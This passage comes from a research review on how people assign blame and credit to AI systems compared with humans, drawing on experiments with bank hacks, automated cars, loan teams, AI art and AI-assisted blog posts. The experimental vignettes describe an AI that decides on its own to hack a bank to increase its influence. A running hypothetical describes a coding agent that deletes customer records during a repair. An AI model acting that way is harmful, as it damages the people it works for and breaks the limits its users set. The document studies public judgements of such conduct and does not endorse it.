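Letting the AI set its own goal did not increase the blame it received. In that version, Henry merely tells the AI about his political ambitions, and it infers that money would increase its own influence. If blame simply rose with autonomy, this AI should have been blamed more, and its ratings were low enough to leave room for an increase. Perhaps participants cared only about who chose the crime, which was the AI in both cases. Perceived mind doesn't explain the result any better, since an AI with ambitions seems more like a mind than one that follows a vague request. It is also odd that participants blamed Henry as much when he asked for nothing as when he asked for money.

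### Swapping roles and adding parties

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and Henry hacked the bank. The table compares the blame a human and an AI received in the same role.

| What the party did | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hack | 57 | 87 |
| Carried out an order to hack | 47 | 87 |
| Asked only for money | 26 | 50 |
| Chose to hack and did it | 74 | 94 |

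The human got more blame in every position. In both swapped stories, participants also judged Henry more of a cause than the AI, by 84 to 56 when he followed the AI's order and by 93 to 27 when he chose the hack himself.

People blamed the human hacker more than the AI, and the difference was largest, at 40 points, when the hacker was carrying out an order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human can refuse an instruction more easily than an AI can. When the hacker had also chosen the hack, the difference was 20 points, as we would expect if freedom mattered. The remaining 20 points could reflect the human's richer mind, or doubt that even this AI really had a choice. These comparisons combine two experiments with separate participants, whose average ages were 38 and 45, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

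Another experiment also measured blame for the AI's developer. In the version where Henry orders the hack, the developer had learned from testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants gave the developer 78 points of blame, compared with 88 for Henry and 49 for the AI. The developer neither chose the hack nor wanted it, so freedom to choose the harmful act cannot be the only basis for blame. The developer's obligation and capacity to prevent harm, two factors in Malle and colleagues' path model, explain the score better.

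In the version where the AI chooses the hack, the developer had not tested security adequately, and Henry had left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. Despite this extra carelessness, Henry received less blame than in the earlier story without a developer (36 versus 50). The AI's blame changed much less (68 versus 74). Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human affects only how people judge the other humans.

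Their last experiment, which added no new human to the story, casts doubt on that conclusion. It split the AI into a language model, which interpreted the request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. When the AI chose the hack, Henry's blame was only 28. Adding parties of any kind to the story seems to reduce the user's blame, even though participants rated everyone separately.

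In the same version, participants blamed the tool more than the language model (79 versus 70), although the language model did the planning. We might expect the reverse if perceived mind drove blame, but this is weak evidence against that idea because the tool was closer to the damage and acted autonomously once it had its instructions.

### Working alongside an AI

The bank stories state who chose the crime. In many real failures nobody knows who made the mistake, and people may then fall back on what they assume about humans and machines. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this situation, with 1,801 online participants. Each participant read about a team that assesses loan applications, made up of either two people or one person and "an Artificial Intelligence system". In the story, an audit finds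 the team responsible for an error but does not identify which member made it. Participants divided the responsibility using a slider with one team member at each end, which is a fixed-share rating.

| Error | Person judged | Person's share, paired with an AI | Person's share, paired with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (first experiment) | Oneself | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified client information | An employee | 65 | 51 |
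| Wrong file numbers | An employee | 65 | 54 |
| Loans beyond clients' means | Oneself | 59 | 48 |
| Discriminatory lending (fourth experiment) | An employee | 64 | 55 |
| Discriminatory lending (fourth experiment) | Oneself | 56 | 45 |

Participants assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility to a person paired with an AI than to one paired with a human, and the shift was about as large for a trivial filing error as for falsified records. It also appeared when participants judged themselves, although self-serving attribution would lead us to expect them to blame the machine. Nyilasy and colleagues ruled out one explanation for this, that working with an AI threatens people's sense of their own worth and so prompts them to admit mistakes. Participants felt no more threatened by an AI partner than by a human one, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility.

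The slider made participants divide a fixed total, so the shift does not show that they thought worse of the employee. They may have considered software less blameworthy than a colleague. In all but the first experiment, one of the three questions asked who should bear most of the punishment, and it is hard to see how anyone would punish a lending system.

To explain the shift, Nyilasy and colleagues measured perceived autonomy in the experiment about falsified information and file numbers. The 602 participants used sliders to indicate which team member had more autonomy, such as freedom to plan the work and independence in making decisions. On average, they placed the employee at about 71 when the partner was an AI and 53 when it was a human. Perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point difference in responsibility, which is less than half.

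In the final experiment, 601 participants instead rated the partner's mind from 1 to 7, judging whether it could tell right from wrong, understand how others feel, remember things and make plans. They gave the AI about 3.6 and the human colleague between 4.6 and 5.0. These ratings did not reliably predict how participants divided responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that perceived autonomy, not perceived mind, explains the shift.

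Their measures favored the autonomy explanation over the mind explanation. The autonomy questions compared the team members on the same kind of slider as the responsibility questions, so anyone inclined to move sliders toward the human would have created a link between the two. The mind questions used a different scale and covered only the partner. The mind score also averaged agency with experience, which had opposite links with the robot's responsibility in Kawai and colleagues' game and so could cancel out. No experiment measured both autonomy and mind, so we cannot tell whether one would still matter after accounting for the other.

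Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the experiments, meaning they did not publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Preregistration matters most for results near the usual cut-off for statistical significance, such as the first experiment's 7-point difference (p = .036). The statistical evidence for the later differences is much stronger. But all of the differences come from imagined errors at a bank, and the stories gave no clue about the cause. Someone investigating the overnight deletion would have the coding agent's log, which would probably outweigh any assumption about who is usually in charge. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing whether the effect reverses when an AI has broad authority to act, much as it did in Carro and Lagnado's story.

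### Car crashes with one driver or two

Research on automated cars appears contradictory until we separate crashes with a single driver from those in which a human and a machine share control, with one driving while the other monitors and can take over. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. The researchers averaged separate ratings of blame and causation, each from 0 to 100. They collected most of their data in 2017, when such cars were still a novelty.

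When the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved, participants mainly blamed the one who swerved, and it hardly mattered whether that driver was the human or the machine. When the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, both had made a mistake, and participants blamed the human more. The difference was about 17 points in each of the first two experiments, 11 points when the story looked like a newspaper article, and only 2.6 points in a nationally representative US sample of 2,000 people. The human was consistently blamed more, but the effect may be small among the wider public.

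Sharing control with a human also reduced the machine's blame. The machine scored 68 in a car with two machine drivers, 57 with a human as the backup, and 53 with a human as the main driver. The machine presumably had the same mental abilities in each car but less independence when a human could override it, so perceived autonomy explains the drop more easily than perceived mind. However, a machine that fills both roles has also failed in both, which could explain its higher score just as well. Awad and colleagues leave the cause open and call for research on what sort of mind people see in such a car.

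With only one driver, the result reverses. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, had 198 people and then another 317 read about crashes caused by either a human or a machine driving alone. In both experiments, participants blamed the machine somewhat more for the same mistake. This is a problem for both accounts, since a human driver has more mind and more freedom than a car. Participants also thought machines slightly more likely than humans to make the mistake, so they did not expect machines to be better drivers. Franklin and colleagues think people may hold machines to a higher standard.

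Participants may also blame the car as a way of blaming the company behind it. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues gave 2,647 people stories about accidents. Participants again blamed automated cars more than human drivers when the details were missing. They heavily blamed associated parties, such as the car company, only when the car was automated. In a shared-control crash, by contrast, people can blame the human in the driving seat.

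That human may have had little real control. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) reports that people blame drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably avoid. Drivers who supervise automation for long periods lose track of the situation and may need more time to recover than an emergency allows. If observers are judging freedom at all, they are judging the freedom the driver's role seems to give, which can be much greater than the freedom the driver had.

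Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, removed supervision. In three studies with 628 participants, a human and a machine acted independently in settings that included driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and the effect of breaking a norm on blame did not differ between humans and machines. We would expect this if supervision explains why humans usually get more blame. But it conflicts with the 20-point difference between Henry and the AI when each had chosen the hack. Finding no difference is also weaker evidence than finding one, because a study can miss a small effect.

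### Is autonomy a rival to agency or part of it?

The disagreement is partly about words. Carro and Lagnado write that they use "agency" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, because freedom to choose goals and means is the only part of agency they varied. Dawtry and Callan include the freedom to behave differently in the same situation in their definition of agency, so autonomy is one of its components. Nyilasy and colleagues distinguish autonomy, which concerns what an AI has the authority to do within an organisation, from perceived mind, which concerns what it is mentally able to do.

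A system can have the authority to act without the ability to plan, and vice versa. A coding agent may be able to plan a complicated repair but need the user's approval for every command. A simple clean-up script may have full permission to delete files without being able to plan anything. The script is independent, but it doesn't quite have freedom of choice, because it never weighs one option against another. Autonomy is separate from agency if it means independence from human control, but it requires some agency if it means choosing between options.

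People also seem to infer mind from autonomy. Dawtry and Callan's label "autonomous robot" raised perceived agency but not perceived experience. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* similarly predicts that prompting people to think of an AI as autonomous will make them see more mind in it. Perceived autonomy may therefore increase blame partly by increasing perceived agency, in which case it would make little sense to ask which of the two matters.

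Other results suggest that perceived mind and perceived autonomy can affect blame in opposite directions. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper on robot errors, contrasts an earlier experiment on robot autonomy with a study in which people held partners with less perceived agency more responsible. In the autonomy experiment, by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan, blame shifted toward the robot when participants learned that it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it, according to NC State University. In Kawai and colleagues' game, participants also held the robot less responsible when they perceived more agency in it, although every partner had the same two options, so freedom and ability could affect blame differently.

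Knowledge, which is central to Kneer and Stuart's explanation of blame, complicates both accounts. In the bank story, the AI's perceived foresight rose with its freedom, so knowledge could explain some of the extra blame.

### An experiment to separate them

A fair test would vary freedom and mental ability independently and keep the AI's knowledge constant. Suppose all participants read that the coding agent recorded in its log that a folder held customer records, then deleted the folder to make room for the repair. Half also read that it could have cleared several other folders instead, and the rest read that a disk fault had left this folder as the only one it could clear. A fault is better than an order from the user because it limits the agent without making a human look guilty. Having no alternative also makes the deletion easier to justify, so researchers would need to ask participants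 how justified they thought it was.

Half of each group would read that the agent can plan several steps ahead and work out what customers want, and the other half that it tries repairs from a fixed list. Before learning about the harm, participants would rate the agent's mind, as in Dawtry and Callan's military experiment, and also its autonomy. They would then rate the agent, the user, the deployer and the developer on separate scales.

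If only freedom matters, having alternatives should increase blame equally for both agents. If only perceived mind matters, the planner should get more blame whether or not it had alternatives. If freedom matters only for an agent that can use it, having alternatives should increase blame for the planner but make little difference for the other agent.

The last pattern is the hardest to detect. If the alternatives had an effect of a third of a standard deviation for both agents, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting it with about 280 participants. They would need about 1,130 to have the same chance of showing that the alternatives had this effect only for the planner. Some participants may still infer from the alternatives alone that the agent can plan, and researchers could check how often that happened using the ratings collected before the deletion.

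## Do people credit an AI for success as readily as they blame it for failure?

Nearly all the experiments so far used scenarios with bad outcomes, such as a hack, a crash or a discriminatory loan, so they measured blame, not credit. The studies that do measure credit make three different comparisons, which are easy to confuse.

One comparison is between the credit an AI gets for a success and the blame it gets for a failure. For the coding agent, the question is whether observers credit it for the overnight repair as strongly as they blame it for the lost customer data. Another comparison is between the AI and a human who gets the same result, such as a contractor who fixes the same bug. The last is between a person who uses AI and the same person working without it. For example, *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment on how much credit a fictional blogger deserves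 for a useful post, with or without help from a language model. The next section covers this last comparison because it is about the user.

The results of the first two comparisons can seem contradictory. Suppose observers give an AI 60 points of credit for a success and 40 points of blame for a failure, and give a human 90 points of each. The AI gets more credit than blame, but less credit than the human does.

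### More responsibility for a safe outcome than for a crash

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) made the first comparison directly in *Intelligence brings responsibility*. Their 746 online participants each read one story about a driver who reaches a junction in bad visibility while another car approaches from the right with priority. The driver's car had an AI assistant that was either on or off. When it was on, it advised the driver by speaking or vibrating the steering wheel. In total, 388 participants read a version that ended in a crash, and 358 read one in which the driver escaped safely.

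Participants rated their agreement with statements about the driver's responsibility and, separately, the assistant's. They used sliders that ran from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree), so two ratings could differ by up to 200 points.

| Difference in responsibility, in points | Crash | Crash averted |
|---|---|---|
| AI: assistant on compared with off | +47 | +137 |
| Driver: assistant on compared with off | −28 | −43 |
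| AI compared with driver, assistant on | −68 | +14 |

When the assistant was on, participants held it 86 points more responsible if the driver avoided the crash than if the crash happened. Their ratings of the driver's responsibility differed by only 3 points between the two outcomes. They held the assistant and the driver about equally responsible for avoiding the crash (the 14-point difference was not statistically reliable in the main analysis), but held the driver far more responsible when the crash happened. Ratings of blame and praise followed the same pattern. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated the wheel, although a voice is a humanlike cue that might suggest a mind.

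In a follow-up, 194 people read the crash story with a mechanical warning device that did not use AI. Switching this device on did not reliably change the responsibility people assigned to it or to the driver. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with a warning system only when it uses AI. The contrast is clear for the systems but less clear for the driver, whose responsibility fell by 17 points with the mechanical device and by 28 with the AI. The follow-up also had no version in which the driver avoided the crash, so we don't know whether people would have credited the mechanical device too. They might well have, since drivers often say that good brakes saved them.

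In every version, participants described the AI assistant as more of a tool than an agent. Longin and colleagues think this conflicts with how much responsibility participants gave it. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because "responsible" can just mean that something caused an outcome, and a tool can prevent a crash. The praise ratings are harder to explain this way. But the researchers did not measure perceived agency or experience, so the study cannot show that people who credited the assistant saw a mind in it.

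### Did the warning system do anything wrong?

The 86-point difference may reflect leniency toward the AI, depending on what the assistant did before the crash. Longin and colleagues say the two versions of the story differ in outcome, which they link to what the driver "manages or fails to do". This suggests that the assistant gave the same help both times and that the driver acted on it successfully in only one version.

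If participants understood the story that way, it was reasonable not to blame the assistant. A correct warning helps prevent a crash when the driver reacts in time, but it does not help cause one when the driver fails to react. Similarly, a smoke alarm that wakes a family gets some credit for saving them, but nobody blames it if the family hears it and stays in bed. In Malle and colleagues' path model, an observer would decide that the assistant did not cause the crash and would never consider what it intended or could have prevented.

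The finding may therefore not apply to the coding agent, which deletes the data itself. To test whether people are lenient toward AI, researchers would need another version in which the assistant warns too late or tells the driver that the road is clear. They would also need to assign people to the outcomes at random. Longin and colleagues recruited the crash and no-crash groups in separate stages, although the groups were similar in age and education, and their responses differed too much for recruitment to be a likely explanation.

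A comparison with a human adviser would also be useful. Longin and colleagues cite research showing that people see human advisers as more in control, and so more responsible, when things go well than when they go badly. People may therefore have judged the AI as they would any adviser, in which case the asymmetry would have little to do with AI.

### When a human gets the same result

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) makes the second comparison in most of its experiments. It compares how nearly 6,000 people in the United States reacted to stories in which either a human or a machine does the same thing. In one set, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can either save half the town for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success. Between 150 and 200 people judged each version.

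When the gamble failed and many people died, participants judged the politician's decision more morally correct than the algorithm's and liked the politician more. They also preferred the politician, and were more willing to hire or promote them, when the same gamble succeeded and everyone survived. When the politician or algorithm chose the safe option, participants' moral judgements of the two were almost the same. Hidalgo and colleagues obtained similar results with a forest fire or a hurricane instead of the tsunami.

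They suggest that people judge the algorithm more harshly after failure because they see it as a faulty system, but see the politician who gambles and loses as someone who was trying to do the right thing. After success, participants thought the politician had acted more intentionally than the algorithm, which could explain why they gave the politician more credit.

In stories about bias in hiring, university admissions, pay or policing, by contrast, participants tended to judge a human who discriminated more harshly than an algorithm or robot that did the same. When the human or machine made a biased process fairer, participants were somewhat more willing to promote the human. They thus reacted more strongly to the human in both cases, though most of the differences were small. Willingness to promote is an imperfect measure of credit, because people may dislike giving an algorithm more power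 even if it has performed well.

*Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2022) found a similar pattern in commerce. According to its abstract, consumers were more likely to buy and more satisfied when a worse-than-expected offer came from an AI rather than a human, but they responded better to a human when the offer was better than expected. Consumers saw weaker intentions behind the AI's offers. They did not think it was selfish when it charged too much or kind when it charged too little. The paper measured reactions to the offer, which are related to, but not the same as, blame and credit for the seller.

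Across these studies, people fairly consistently give an AI less credit than a human for the same good result. The evidence on blame is much less consistent. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a review of research on the public desire to punish AI, finds that people typically blame humans more than AI for the same action. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites several studies in which people blamed AI more. In Kawai and colleagues' money game, where the cause of the disappointing result was unclear, participants held human, robot and computer partners about equally responsible.

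### Judging humans by intentions and machines by outcomes

Hidalgo and colleagues propose a rule that accounts for some of this disagreement: people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They express it as a "moral function" that predicts how wrong someone will find an action:

*W = B₁H + B₂I + B₃HI*

*W* is perceived wrongness, *H* is perceived harm and *I* is perceived intention, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight *B₁* is the effect of harm when there is no intention, *B₂* is the effect of intention when there is no harm, and *B₃* is any extra effect of the two together. The researchers estimated these weights separately for humans and machines, allowing for some people being harsher judges than others. Judgements of machines depended mainly on harm, while the combination of harm and intention mattered more in judgements of humans.

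The rule implies that people will judge machines more harshly than humans for accidents, since good intentions do little to excuse a machine, and humans more harshly for harm that looks deliberate. Several earlier results fit this. People blamed Henry more than the AI when each chose to hack the bank, but they blamed automated cars more than human drivers for crashes with a single driver. *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found weaker moral reactions to unethical decisions by AI than by humans, and lower perceived agency and experience accounted for the difference. Awad and colleagues' results on crashes with shared control fit less well, because participants blamed the human more even though the failure was unintentional.

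Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the model. It treats harm and intention as inputs, but people's ratings of both depend on whether they are judging a human or a machine. Someone who already considers a machine's action wrong may also rate it as more harmful, so the strong link between ratings of harm and wrongness does not prove that people judge machines by how much harm they cause.

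### Five explanations and what they predict

Psychologists have found that people assign credit and blame differently even when they judge only other humans. *A Theory of Moral Praise* (Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro, 2020) argues that the two judgements serve different purposes. Blame helps people to punish wrongdoing and decide whom to avoid. Wrongly blaming someone can harm an innocent person, end a friendship or provoke retaliation, so people check carefully who caused the harm, whether they meant it and how bad it was. Praise mainly helps people to build relationships with those who will cooperate. Undeserved praise does little harm, so people pay less attention to those details and more to motives and character.

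There is fairly broad evidence that people assign praise and blame differently. Anderson and colleagues found 22 published papers that compared praise with blame, or reactions to good and bad acts more generally, and 20 of them reported asymmetries consistent with the theory. In one, people thought worse of someone who broke a promise than of someone who kept it, but no better of someone who did more than they had promised. In others, people blamed someone less for a harmful act if it was impulsive, but did not praise someone less for a good act if it was impulsive.

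The theory suggests that people should rarely give an AI credit, because few think that software has a good character or want to form an alliance with it. But undeserved praise for an AI does little harm, so people might give it freely. They might blame an AI freely too. Joo points out that it does not face the consequences that a wrongly accused person would, which may make it a convenient target. The theory also covers only moral praise, such as praise for making a sacrifice to help someone. Crediting the coding agent with a clever repair is praise for an achievement, which Anderson and colleagues set aside.

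A different explanation is outcome bias, the tendency to judge the same decision more favourably after a success than after a failure. Suppose the coding agent runs a risky clean-up command without checking what is in a folder. If the folder turns out to be empty, observers may admire the agent's speed. If it contained customer records, the same command looks reckless. Outcome bias alone does not predict whether credit will be larger or smaller than blame, or that people will treat an AI differently from a human. Hidalgo and colleagues' rule does predict a difference between AI and humans, since outcomes should matter more in judgements of machines.

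People may also expect machines not to make mistakes. In the first of six studies in *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required* (Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro, 2024), participants thought that actions beyond a person's duty deserved more praise, and were less likely to happen, than actions that merely fulfilled it. By the same reasoning, an AI that people expect to work should get little credit when it succeeds and a lot of blame when it fails. This expectation could also explain why people quickly lose trust in algorithms after an error, a problem for human oversight that a later section covers.

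| Explanation | AI's credit compared with its own blame | AI compared with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Praise depends more on motives and character | Less credit than blame | Less credit for the AI |
| Outcome bias | Reactions follow the outcome, with no clear prediction about which is larger | No difference by itself |
| Intention matters less for machines | No clear prediction | More blame for accidents and less for deliberate harm |
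| Machines should not make mistakes | Less credit than blame | Less credit and more blame for the AI |
| The AI only gave a correct warning | More credit than blame | No difference from a human adviser |

The last row gives the simple explanation that Longin and colleagues' stories suggest, and it is the only one in the table that clearly predicts their result. Their assistant got a lot of credit for doing what such a system is for, which counts against the idea that people take a working machine for granted. So does Franklin and colleagues' finding that people thought machines slightly more likely than humans to make a driving mistake, at least for automated cars. People may expect more of other products. If coding agents repair most bugs without trouble, people may come to find the overnight fix unremarkable but still be shocked by the deletion.

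None of these explanations fits all the results, partly because the AI does something different in each study. The tsunami algorithm makes a moral choice, the driving assistant gives advice and the consumer's AI presents an offer. People may well judge these acts by different standards.

### Does a perceived mind change the difference?

A study can answer this only if it varies or measures how much mind people see in an AI and includes both good and bad outcomes. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) does both. Its stories are based on *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that an art collective produced with a machine-learning algorithm and that sold at Christie's for $432,500 in 2018. In one version, the AI's artwork sells at a prestigious auction house, and in the other it breaks copyright law and leads to a fine.

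In the first experiment, participants who saw the AI as more humanlike gave it more responsibility. The correlation was .50 when the artwork led to a fine and .21 when it sold well. This suggests that seeing a mind in an AI adds more to its blame than to its credit. However, the researchers decided to compare the two outcomes after collecting the data, and the correlations come from only about 130 people. Participants also answered the questions about humanlike qualities last, so holding the AI responsible could have led them to see it as more humanlike.

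The second experiment, with about 320 people, varied the AI's description instead. Some participants read about an AI that a human artist used as a tool, and others about an AI artist that acted as an agent. The agent description increased the responsibility people assigned to the AI, with no sign that the increase depended on whether the outcome was good or bad (p = .34). This is better evidence about cause than the first experiment, but it does not prove that the increase was equal for good and bad outcomes, because an experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate difference. The description also changed both what the AI did and how humanlike it sounded, and Epstein and colleagues say they cannot separate the two.

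Calling the AI an agent also led participants to assign less responsibility to the artist who used it and more to the technologist who created the algorithm. When participants divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans, their allocations shifted in the same direction. These shifts, too, did not reliably differ between the sale and the fine.

The consumer experiments similarly suggest that people react more strongly to a more humanlike AI, both positively and negatively. In *Bad News?*, humanlike design made people see stronger intentions in the AI and helped it get credit for a better offer, but it also made people react worse to a disappointing one. The American Marketing Association's *Strategies for Leveraging AI in the Customer Experience* describes the researchers' test of this with an overpriced Uber ride, and concludes that making an AI humanlike can harm the customer's experience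 when an offer falls short.

Another experiment shows why the effect on blame may depend on the kind of failure. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) gave 625 people in Britain one of five descriptions of Alice. She was a human in one description and a machine in the other four, which combined high or low agency with high or low experience. Participants then judged Alice's part in nine bad outcomes, including the failed tsunami rescue, a biased admissions process and a car accident. Describing the machine as having more agency made intention matter more and harm matter less, so people judged it more like the human. Differences in experience had no consistent effect.

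The study's equations give the following predictions for perceived wrongness, where 0 is the lowest possible rating and 1 the highest:

| Who is judged | Severe harm, no intention | Severe harm, full intention |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Machine with high agency | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Machine with low agency | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Giving the machine more agency makes a severe accident seem less wrong and deliberate harm seem more wrong. In an accident, a capable machine may get some of the benefit of the doubt that people give to humans. But the table shows extreme cases. With the harm and intention ratings typical in the study, the three predictions are much closer together, at about 0.34 for the human, 0.35 for the high-agency machine and 0.39 for the low-agency one. The exact figures are also uncertain because Zhang and colleagues built the equations only from effects that were statistically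 significant in two different analyses. None of the nine stories had a good outcome, so we can't tell from this study whether agency would affect credit in the same way.

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure credit, blame and mind attribution together for language models or AI agents. The bank stories in Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* involve such systems, but none ends in a success. Hu and colleagues measured perceived mind but asked only about unethical decisions. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors assign only fault, for harm involving generative AI. The best evidence on credit therefore comes from studies published in 2023 or earlier, which covered an art-generating algorithm, a driving assistant and sales agents.

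On that evidence, seeing more of a mind in an AI probably increases both the credit and the blame it gets, with no reliable sign that one rises more than the other. The gap between credit and blame would then stay about the same, while reactions to the AI would become more like reactions to a human. Accidents may be an exception, since greater agency made them seem less wrong. If blame does rise more than credit, as the correlations in the art study suggest, the gap would shrink for a driving assistant that already gets more credit than blame, and grow for a coding agent that people blame readily but rarely thank.

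## How are people judged, and how do they judge themselves, when they use AI?

People usually get less credit for good work done with an AI than for the same work done unaided. When the work turns out badly, using an AI often doesn't reduce the blame. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* that this difference arises because credit and blame have different requirements.

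### A higher bar for credit

People earn credit through effort, talent or sacrifice, and AI can make all three unnecessary. But they can still be blamed just for being careless when they use it. *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023) says that AI "elevates the bar for earning credit" and leaves the standards for blame where they were. The philosopher John Danaher, a co-author, quotes this central passage in a blog post with the same title.

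Suppose the engineer typed one sentence before going home, telling the coding agent to fix the payment page and allowing it to delete files. If the page works in the morning, the engineer deserves little praise, but if the customer's records are gone, the engineer may have been negligent in typing that sentence without checking for a backup.

Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Owning what one did not make*, give a further reason why people should still be blamed for work even when they no longer put in the effort. A manager who approves an email that a secretary drafted is answerable for sending it. Similarly, a person who publishes an AI's text is answerable for it because they had the authority to hold it back. Hong and colleagues predict, but do not test, that handing work to an AI reduces a person's credit more than their blame, compared with handing the same work to another human.

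The argument's claim about blame is less secure than its claim about credit. Using an AI could excuse a person who couldn't have foreseen its mistake, or it could count as a fault in itself if everyone knows that the tool makes things up. In Longin and colleagues' driving stories, the driver got less credit and less blame when the AI assistant was on. Credit fell more than blame, as the argument predicts, but the argument doesn't account for the fall in blame.

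### Testing the argument with a blog post

Earp and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original argument, tested it in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*. They analysed 1,802 answers collected between July and September 2023 from the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who produced a blog post by hand from information on the internet, with a standard language model such as ChatGPT, or with a personalised model trained further on Robin's own earlier writing. Robin then skimmed the post and published it. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much credit Robin deserved for the useful post or how much blame for the harmful one.

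The table gives the change in Robin's score compared with writing the post by hand. An asterisk marks changes that were statistically reliable.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

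Robin received less credit in all three countries for using the standard model. Using it did not reliably reduce Robin's blame in any of them, and increased it in the United Kingdom. Singapore is missing from the table because, due to a programming error, participants in the no-AI version saw information about language models before they gave their ratings.

Personalising the model restored about three-quarters of the lost credit in the United Kingdom and the United States. In Singapore, Robin got 17.6 points more credit with the personalised model than with the standard one. In China the gain was only 5.1 points, which could be due to chance. Participants who explained their ratings often said that the personalised model drew on Robin's own ideas and past work. Robin put no more effort into this post, so these participants were apparently crediting Robin's earlier effort.

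If past work counts toward credit, it might also count toward blame, since a model trained on someone's careless writing could reproduce their mistakes. Chinese participants blamed Robin 5.3 points more for using the personalised model than the standard one, but the difference was no longer reliable after the researchers adjusted for experience with language models and attitudes to technology. Past mistakes also cannot explain why British participants blamed Robin more for using the standard model, which had learned nothing from Robin. This unexpected result still needs an explanation. British participants may have thought it especially careless to skim a text that a machine wrote, although Robin skimmed the handwritten post too.

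In every version and country, Robin's average blame for the harmful post was higher than the average credit for the useful one. But the two scores are on different scales, so this gap is not direct evidence of the asymmetry. Fifty points of credit and 50 points of blame may not be equally strong judgements, and dangerous disinformation may be a more serious matter than useful advice, whoever wrote it. It is safer to compare answers to the same question about Robin with and without AI, as in the table. Even then, blame had little room to rise if it was already close to 100 for the handwritten post.

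Some of the differences between countries could reflect who was excluded. Earp and colleagues excluded 30% of the British participants and 28% of the Americans, mostly for failing a question about the story, but only about 10% of the Chinese participants. Attitudes may also have changed since 2023, when using a language model to write was still new to most people.

Participants rated only Robin, so we don't know whether they gave the lost credit to the AI or to nobody. Porsdam Mann and colleagues worried about the second possibility, which they call an achievement gap, where useful things get made but no human can claim them as an achievement. One American participant wrote that the model "did all of the work", which sounds like credit for the AI. Participants were also not asked how much mind they saw in the AI.

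### Help from an AI or from a friend

Testing Hong and colleagues' prediction requires comparing AI help with human help. Magni and Tang (2026) did this in *The Bot Made Me Do It* with 341 business students in Singapore. The students imagined preparing a presentation from a spreadsheet that a colleague, Alex, had put together with help from either ChatGPT or a friend. They worked with the spreadsheet themselves, and in half the cases it contained obvious errors, such as misspelled months and faulty sums. They held Alex somewhat more responsible if ChatGPT had helped than if a friend had (5.20 versus 4.87). Nyilasy and colleagues found a similar shift toward the human in their lending teams.

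Magni and Tang's figures support a narrower claim than their conclusion that using AI increases the penalty for mistakes. Alex's use of ChatGPT had no reliable overall effect on how students evaluated Alex's performance. Students who held Alex more responsible did rate the good and bad spreadsheets further apart, but the regression results suggest that this was because they rated the good one higher, with almost no change for the bad one. So the study is reasonable evidence that people hold an AI user more responsible than someone who asked a friend, but weak evidence that they evaluate the AI user more harshly for the same error.

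People may hold AI users more responsible partly because they assume the user could have stepped in. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (2024) found that people blamed a human more for an AI's mistake if the human had the option of taking control. This was true even when the human had no time to do so, as in a self-driving car crash. When ChatGPT helps with the spreadsheet, Alex is the only person who could have caught the errors, whereas a friend who helped could also have checked it and answered for it.

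### Credit for equal contributions

People who use AI get less credit than people who work alone, but more than people who work with another person. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing a document at work, half with an AI system and half with a human colleague. For each of 18 kinds of contribution, participants decided who should be an author and in what position. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −3 (the participant is the sole author) to 3 (the partner is), with 0 meaning equal authorship.

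| What the partner did | AI partner | Human partner | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 | Yes |
| Elaborated on ideas | −1.17 | −0.69 | Yes |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 | No |
| Wrote about half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 | Yes |
| Turned notes into a finished text | −0.04 | 0.17 | No |
| Wrote the whole text when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 | Yes |
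| Wrote the whole text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 | No |

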